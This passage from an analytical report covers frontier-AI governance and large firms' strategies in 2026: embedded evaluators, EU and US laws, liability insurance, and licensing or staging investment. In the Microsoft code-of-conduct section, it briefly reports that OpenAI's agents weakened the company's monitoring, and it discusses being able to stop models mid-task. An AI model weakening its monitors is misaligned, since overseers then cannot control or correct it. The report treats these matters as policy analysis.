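### Assessors with a desk inside the company

Two AI companies have gone further than the accord requires. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

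OpenAI followed in mid-November with four groups, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

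Unlike ordinary outside testers, embedded assessors don't have to wait for a nearly finished model, so they can examine systems that staff are already using internally. They can also see how the company reacts to a bad result, whereas an outside tester usually sees only the model.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR can only publish. Google ended outside review at DeepMind's health business when it took the business over. An AI company could end these arrangements too, though doing so soon after a critical report would look bad.

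No large technology firm appears to have announced the same access. Google had outsiders test Gemini 4 Argon, but testing a model is different from working inside the company that builds it. The accord requires Google and Meta to hire auditors by the end of the year. They could choose embedded assessors, but hiring a consultant to read documents for a week could also satisfy the accord's wording.

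### Laws already in force

The EU has the strictest rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them, among other duties. Those with the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

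The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories agree not to go ahead with a model until they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the same duties.

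The EU has postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants and software inside medical devices. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that these duties now begin in two stages, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay helps companies that sell or use such systems, but it doesn't change what Google or Meta must do about a frontier model.

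California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it must not punish staff who report dangers. Because the developer must follow its framework, the attorney general can enforce a promise to pause that the framework contains. This also gives the company a reason to promise less, which it can do because it writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

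New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, so the final law is mostly about disclosure too.

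EU fines can be far larger than California's. In the earlier example, a firm with $150 billion of AI equipment loses about $2.3 billion of its value for each month of delay. A $1 million fine in California equals the loss from about 20 minutes of delay. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its largest possible EU fine would be about $6 billion, equal to the loss from more than two and a half months of delay. A company that cared only about money might well break the California law to release a model a day earlier, but would think harder about breaking the European one. However, the Commission rarely imposes the maximum, and a public finding that a company lied about safety could cost it more than a Californian fine.

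The training-compute thresholds that determine which models a law covers matter as much as the fines. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold, so the duty to report on each new frontier model may not apply to some of the most capable ones. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers them. Legislators could also define frontier models by what they can do, but someone would have to test each model before knowing whether the law applied.

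### Would a duty of care slow anyone down?

A law can slow companies without regulating their speed directly. If every developer had to complete a three-month outside assessment before release, each would lose some time, but none would fall behind the others because of it. In Gan's 75% scenario, delaying all developers equally removes about nine-tenths of a laboratory's loss from a month's delay.

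The main advantage of law over voluntary promises is that it can bind competitors to the same rule. A company that would accept a delay under a common rule may refuse to accept it alone. The advantage shrinks if the rule doesn't cover important competitors, as the accord doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. A rule on releases would leave companies free to train stronger models and use them internally while the assessors work, so it would slow sales more than research.

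### Bills before Congress

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, and proposals range from disclosure to an outright ban. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the bipartisan Great American AI Act in mid-2026, and OpenAI published its own blueprint at about the same time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI wants a "reverse federalism" in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would extend existing duties to the whole country without making them much stricter.

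Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would be hard to prove that danger is imminent when the technology's worst failures have never happened. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was not precise enough.

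Only one of these proposals clearly limits speed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Reason* reported in November that the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems that show certain warning signs. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would affect Google or Meta far more than any audit would. Congress has passed neither, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

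### Making the firm pay for harm to others

Regulators have to decide in advance which precautions a company should take. Liability leaves that decision to the company and makes it pay if something goes wrong. In theory, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take that harm into account, and the hazard externality would disappear.

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system can already sue under state law, but they usually have to show that the developer was careless or the product was defective, and that this caused their injury. New EU rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless.

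A company can't pay more than it owns, however. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Compulsory insurance is one answer, because the insurer would have the money and would charge a dangerous firm more than a safe one.

Suppose a firm worth $200 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It could halve that chance with a safety measure that costs $4 billion a year. The measure would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worthwhile for society. Without insurance, the firm would save only $1 billion a year in expected losses, because it can't lose more than the $200 billion it is worth. The table shows how insurance at a fair price changes this.

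| Arrangement | What the firm saves by halving the risk ($bn a year) | Is a $4bn measure worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1 | No |
| $1 trillion of cover, same premium whatever the firm does | 0 | No |
| $300 billion of cover, premium follows the risk | 2.5 | No |
| $600 billion of cover, premium follows the risk | 4 | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion of cover, premium follows the risk | 5 | Yes |

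Insurance with a flat premium is worse than none, because the firm no longer loses anything in a disaster and so has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a client, vary its premium, leave it with part of the loss, refuse to pay if it breaks the policy's terms, or fund safety research. But some have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to hide information and meet requirements only on paper.

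Trout expects insurance to add little for small product failures, since customers already punish a company that sells a bad product. He thinks it could do most for rare disasters that hit people who never bought the product, where market discipline is weakest and people are most prone to overconfidence. Insurers usually exclude such disasters, and AI companies wouldn't buy the right cover by choice, so Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. They couldn't use a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the firm it covers, because the risk would then stay with the firm.

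Owning the insurer together would give each developer a reason to inspect the others. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Each buys $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute. A single insurer also has no competitor to undercut it, so it can be strict. But if it became lax, its customers would have nowhere else to go, and three companies that own their insurer might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

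Insurance could delay a reckless release. If skipping a month of tests raised the chance of the $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 2%, the firm's premium would rise by $10 billion, far more than the $2.3 billion it would save on idle equipment. If the chance rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, the premium would rise by just $1 billion and the firm would skip the tests. Nobody has the data to tell these cases apart, and an insurer that guesses wrong will either go bankrupt or charge for a danger that doesn't exist.

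### When the loss is too large for anyone to pay

The larger problem is that insurers don't have enough money. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, have somewhat more than $700 billion of capital to cover every kind of risk, including hurricanes and earthquakes. The $600 billion of cover at which the safety measure breaks even would use most of it. The American nuclear pool can pay about $16 billion. All the reinsurers' capital would cover less than 2% of the loss from the $50 trillion disaster in the earlier example, and there would be nobody to compensate if a disaster killed everyone.

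Governments usually step in after very large disasters, which reduces companies' incentive to prevent them. If a company expects the state to pay everything above $100 billion, it has little financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster more carefully than a $100 billion one. A government could charge for this protection in advance, but it would have the same difficulty setting the price as an insurer.

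The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round the limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes an accident that could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked. If an incident had one chance in 10,000 of turning into the $50 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $5 billion. A large firm could pay that, and would do so while there was still time to change its behaviour.

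American courts would probably need new legislation to do this, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and keep them in proportion to the actual harm. A judge would also have to quantify the risk in a near miss, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred. The method works only if small accidents come before large ones. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible damage, courts would have no smaller case to decide first. The only useful rules for that kind of danger are those that apply before a company builds or uses the system.

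## What could a large firm do instead?

A large firm can work on AI without racing at full speed by licensing another company's models, buying a stake in a developer, investing in stages, or aiming at a narrower kind of AI. Large firms have tried all four, sometimes in combination. Apple has diverged most from its rivals, cutting its capital spending in a year when Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised theirs steeply.

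### Following and licensing

In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year deal to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple had also tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *apple chose google gemini for siri* (2026). The contract is reportedly not exclusive, so Apple could still buy from either company.

Neither company has disclosed the price. Bloomberg reported before the announcement that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. An analyst quoted in Apple Must's *Apple to pay Google $5 billion for Gemini foundations to AI* suggested up to $5 billion over the contract. That maximum would also work out to $1 billion a year if the contract lasts five years.

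Either figure is small for Apple, whose free cash flow was $136.1 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2026. Apple had expected to spend $14.3 billion on capital expenditure that year (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it spent only $9 billion, down from $12.7 billion the year before, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). Spending the roughly $140 billion that Meta plans for 2026 would have used nearly all of Apple's $145.1 billion in operating cash flow. Instead, Apple paid about $102 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks (Evans, *Apple Q4 financials*, 2026).

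Lower capital expenditure contributed only $3.7 billion of the roughly $37 billion rise in Apple's free cash flow. The rest came from its operations, helped by a 21% rise in iPhone revenue.

Apple also rents computing from cloud companies, and that cost doesn't count as capital expenditure. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, told analysts in July that Apple was spending "quite a bit more" on AI, according to Snell's (2026) transcript, *One last time, this is Tim*. He couldn't yet say what Siri AI, the new assistant built on Gemini, would cost to run. Apple plans to recover some of the cost by selling larger iCloud subscriptions to heavy users. Its research budget grew by 32% to $45.8 billion, though that also covers chips and devices.

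The strategy did make Apple late. It first showed a more personal Siri in June 2024 but didn't release the overhauled assistant until 14 September 2026, with iOS 27 (AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026)). Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over the delay (MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026)). The settlement equals about 0.2% of Apple's annual profit.

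Lost sales would have been a much larger cost, but there is little sign of them. The new Siri came out 12 days before the financial year ended, so Apple achieved almost all of that year's growth in iPhone revenue without it. Customers evidently didn't yet need Apple to have a leading assistant. That could change if AI makes rivals' phones much more useful.

Reviews of the new assistant are mixed. *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (Viticci, 2026) found the test version much better than the old Siri and expected it to threaten OpenAI. In October, *애플 시총 5조달러 돌파⋯美 상장사 두 번째* (정, 2026) reported that critics still thought it performed worse than its competitors. Apple told analysts in July that it had no agreement yet to offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union and needed to do more work before launching it in China.

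Apple's market value closed above $5 trillion for the first time on 14 October 2026, when its shares were up about 26% for the year, roughly twice the rise in the S&P 500. But investors had marked the company down for two years for missing the AI boom (Dina, 2026, *Apple hits $5tn by sitting out the AI spending race*). They changed their minds although its strategy was much the same, partly because they wanted a refuge from falling AI and chip shares (The Irish Times, 2026, *Apple tops $5tn valuation for first time*). Apple's own shares fell by as much as 4% in November after it forecast lower margins and slower growth in services (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The share price is therefore better evidence of what investors feared in 2026 than of whether licensing will work over ten years.

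Staying out of the race to build data centres hasn't protected Apple from its effects. Data centres have bought so much memory that memory prices have soared, and Apple has raised the prices of Macs and iPads. Cook called it a "hundred-year flood". But if the AI boom collapsed, Apple could probably buy memory and rent computing more cheaply, while its rivals wrote off their data centres.

Licensing suits Apple partly because people use AI services on iPhones, so better AI from other companies can make Apple's products more useful, as Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* pointed out in mid-2025. A search company that licensed its main rival's model would be in a much weaker position. The article also warns that relying on partners would require Apple to accept a loss of control. Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, describes the particular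 risk in this deal, which puts Gemini on both iPhones and Android phones: Apple's supplier, Google, is also its largest competitor in phone software.

### Buying part of another developer

A stake in an AI developer gives a firm a share of the profits if the developer succeeds. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and by September 2025 it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. When OpenAI reorganised the next month, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and valued its holding at $60.6 billion at the end of September 2025.

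Those values rose further. In February 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding new money, which would make a 27% stake worth nearly $200 billion. In the same month investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about twice as much as the previous September. Even before these increases, Amazon's stake was worth more than seven times what it had paid and Microsoft's more than eleven times, returns that few of Alphabet's moonshots have matched.

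However, as with Waymo's valuation, a shareholder that tried to sell $100 billion of OpenAI stock might get much less, particularly if it was selling because AI was disappointing. A stake can also reduce the owner's profits before it earns anything. OpenAI's losses took $3.1 billion off Microsoft's net income in the third quarter of 2025.

The stakes give their owners little control. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and learned that the board was dismissing Sam Altman only minutes before the public did. It then gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic carry no votes either.

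Microsoft has gained more from its contracts with OpenAI than from its shares in the company. Their October 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after OpenAI reaches AGI. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from later technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. An independent panel must now confirm such a declaration. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which in return gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing supplier.

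An investor can still compete with the company it partly owns. Stratechery described Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI as increasingly frayed because both wanted to sell AI directly to the same customers. It described Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as more stable, since Anthropic had no strong consumer business and was willing to use Amazon's chips.

Both investors have since diversified. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Owning parts of two rivals protects a firm if one overtakes the other, but not if demand for AI falls short of what both expect.

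Buying stakes in AI developers has also not spared Amazon and Microsoft the cost of building data centres. Together they plan about $390 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, partly to provide computing to those developers. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business, or roughly $280 billion. If OpenAI couldn't pay, the lost business would far exceed the $13 billion Microsoft had promised to invest. A firm that wanted a cheap, limited bet on another developer would have to buy shares without also building data centres for it.

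### Committing in stages

A firm that wants to develop its own AI can still fund the work in stages, releasing money only as evidence arrives. This keeps some of the option value in the earlier worked examples, provided the firm can stop before it has spent or promised most of the money. Some parts of an AI programme are much easier to fund in stages than others.

| Commitment | How a firm could stage it | What gets in the way |
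|---|---|---|
| Sites and grid connections | Prepare several sites but build on only some | A connection can take years, so the firm must apply before it knows what it needs |
| Power contracts | Buy some power for the long term and the rest for shorter periods | Companies that build power plants want many years of guaranteed sales |
| Leases | Sign a short first term with a right to renew | The owner wants higher rent or a guarantee |
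| Chips | Order one batch and take an option on the next | Suppliers favour customers who commit early |
| Training runs | Start small and review the results at set points | The firm has already paid for the machines, so stopping saves little cash |

Training runs are the easiest to stop. Developers can train small versions of a model to predict how a larger one will perform. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company predicted the finished model's average error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. A firm can use this method to spot a poor design before committing months of machine time to it, but the method doesn't show how much customers will pay or reliably predict which dangerous abilities the model will have.

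Leases offer more flexibility than their headline values suggest. Meta's lease on its Louisiana data centre has a first term of only four years, with options to extend, though Meta's guarantee to the owners could make leaving early expensive. Power is harder to buy in stages. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. Microsoft will probably replace the chips in its data centres several times before the contract ends.

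Chips matter most because equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost. A firm could order each batch only once customers had reserved most of the previous one, or its latest model had met a preset target. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave another reason for spreading out purchases when he told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he didn't want to be left with years of depreciation on a single generation of chips.

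Microsoft has come closest to trying this. In early 2025 it slowed or paused some early-stage data-centre projects, including $1 billion of construction in Ohio. By the autumn it had too little capacity and committed some $60 billion to renting computing from smaller, specialised companies. It was still short of capacity a year later. Microsoft therefore lost some business by slowing down. The pause may not have been a deliberate test of demand, since OpenAI was also moving some of its future computing to other suppliers.

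Apple had a similar problem in 2026, when it ran short of advanced processors because, as Cook admitted, iPhones and Macs had sold much better than it had forecast. The supply chain had too little spare capacity to make up the difference quickly. An AI firm that waits for proof of demand before ordering could face the same shortage, and its customers could sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

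A firm can stage its investment despite long lead times by securing sites and power first and delaying chip purchases. It can also pay suppliers for the right to buy more chips later. Paying $1 billion for an option on $20 billion of chips would be poor value if the firm was sure to need them, but reasonable if there was a good chance it wouldn't.

Investors in AI developers also invest in stages. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI began with $15 billion, with the other $35 billion to follow once certain conditions were met. In September 2025 the chip company Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing the money as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of equipment. The companies never completed that deal, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Nvidia could reduce the amount because it had signed only a letter of intent.

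Staging could also make a programme safer. A firm could require evidence that its safeguards work before it pays for the next large training run, instead of checking only before release. No large technology firm appears to have tied its chip orders to such a test.

### Narrowing the goal

A firm might decide that some kinds of AI aren't worth building, even if it could afford them. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that would be better than people at important problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, but would stay within limits and under human control. He rejected building an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. Until shortly before the announcement, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself.

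The best argument for a narrower goal is that most of the benefits people want from AI may not require a system that can do everything. A hospital, for example, doesn't need a diagnostic system that can also write software or run a business. In Microsoft's own studies, MAI-DxO, a research system that questions a simulated patient and orders tests, diagnosed difficult published cases much more accurately than physicians did.

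But narrow products may depend on general research. The version of MAI-DxO that Microsoft presented in 2025 coordinated general-purpose language models and did best with one from OpenAI. If specialised systems keep improving mainly because general models do, a firm that builds only the specialised part still relies on others to take the larger risk.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in *THE Journal* that month. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an AI agent could finish an urgent repair only by using a password it had no permission to use, it would have to leave the repair unfinished.

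That rule would forbid what OpenAI's agents did when they weakened the company's monitoring. But writing the rule is much easier than training a model to follow it in situations nobody foresaw. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, though it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The draft therefore binds Microsoft to very little. It sets standards for how models behave, and a company could meet all of them while building as fast as it could. Microsoft can change the text, which doesn't cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models the company also sells. The commitment would be stronger if Microsoft promised to withhold any model that failed a test of the rules and let an outside group run that test.

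In October, Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, 2026). An outside auditor could check whether a company has this ability by trying to stop a model during a task.

The narrower goal has not reduced Microsoft's spending either, most of which serves cloud customers and OpenAI regardless of what Suleyman's team builds. For shareholders, Microsoft's bet is about as large as it would have been without the humanist programme. Any benefit would go mainly to the public, through models that are easier to stop.

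### How the four compare

This table gives rough judgements for a large firm that relied mainly on one alternative.

| Alternative | Cost of failure | Share of the gain if AI succeeds | Ability to stop | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow and license | Low: fees and lost time | Small from models, but possibly large from existing products | High when the contract ends | One fewer builder, but more revenue for the supplier |
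| Invest in another developer | The stake, plus any computing built for the developer | In proportion to the stake | Low: few votes, and the stake is hard to sell in a slump | Speeds it up by funding a competitor |
| Commit in stages | Medium: the money spent or promised so far | Large, unless the firm is too late | High before it orders chips, much lower afterwards | Slows one firm slightly |
| Narrow the goal | High unless the budget shrinks too | Large in the chosen fields, small if general systems take them over | High for a single model, but unchanged for the spending | Little change in speed, but possibly safer models |

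Staging is the most widely useful of the four options, because a firm can combine it with any of the others and still build its own AI. Licensing costs the least, but works best for a firm whose main business gains from other companies' AI. None of the four would slow the industry much if only one firm adopted it, because its rivals could carry on unless a common rule limited their speed.

### What if the leader stops selling?

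The most serious objection to following is that it works only while another firm leads and is willing to sell. Sellers sometimes refuse. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

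A follower's bargaining power depends on its next-best option. Suppose the best model is worth $20 billion a year to a phone company, a rival developer's model is worth $18 billion, and each costs its developer $1 billion a year to supply. The rival would sell for as little as $1 billion, so the leading developer can't charge more than about $3 billion. If the rival withdrew and the phone company's only alternative was its own model, worth $8 billion a year after costs, the leader could charge up to $12 billion. With no alternative, the phone company might pay almost $20 billion.

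Apple is in a fairly strong position by this measure. It has at least three possible suppliers, its contract reportedly isn't exclusive, and it still employs people who build models. Google also has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Apple. It has been paying Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, many times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. Open-weight models are another fallback, because a developer can't take back a model that other companies have downloaded. But the best of them are Chinese, and an American company might hesitate to build its main product on one.

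These protections are weakest in the case that worries the big spenders most, in which one developer builds a system far ahead of all the others. That developer might earn more by using the system itself than by selling access. Alphabet already gives its own AGI research first priority for computing, ahead of Search and Cloud. A licence also covers only what the supplier chooses to release, and the leading developers keep stronger models for themselves. A follower would benefit from ordinary progress in AI but could miss most of the gain from a sudden breakthrough.

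How much a firm should spend to guard against that depends on how likely it thinks such a lead is. So far, rivals have caught up quickly. A follower can protect itself at moderate cost by keeping a capable research team, designing its products so that it can switch suppliers, and securing some sites and power in advance. Apple has enough cash to start building on a very large scale, but it would still have to wait for chips and grid connections. If it began only after its suppliers had stopped selling, it could need years to get enough machines to train a competing model.
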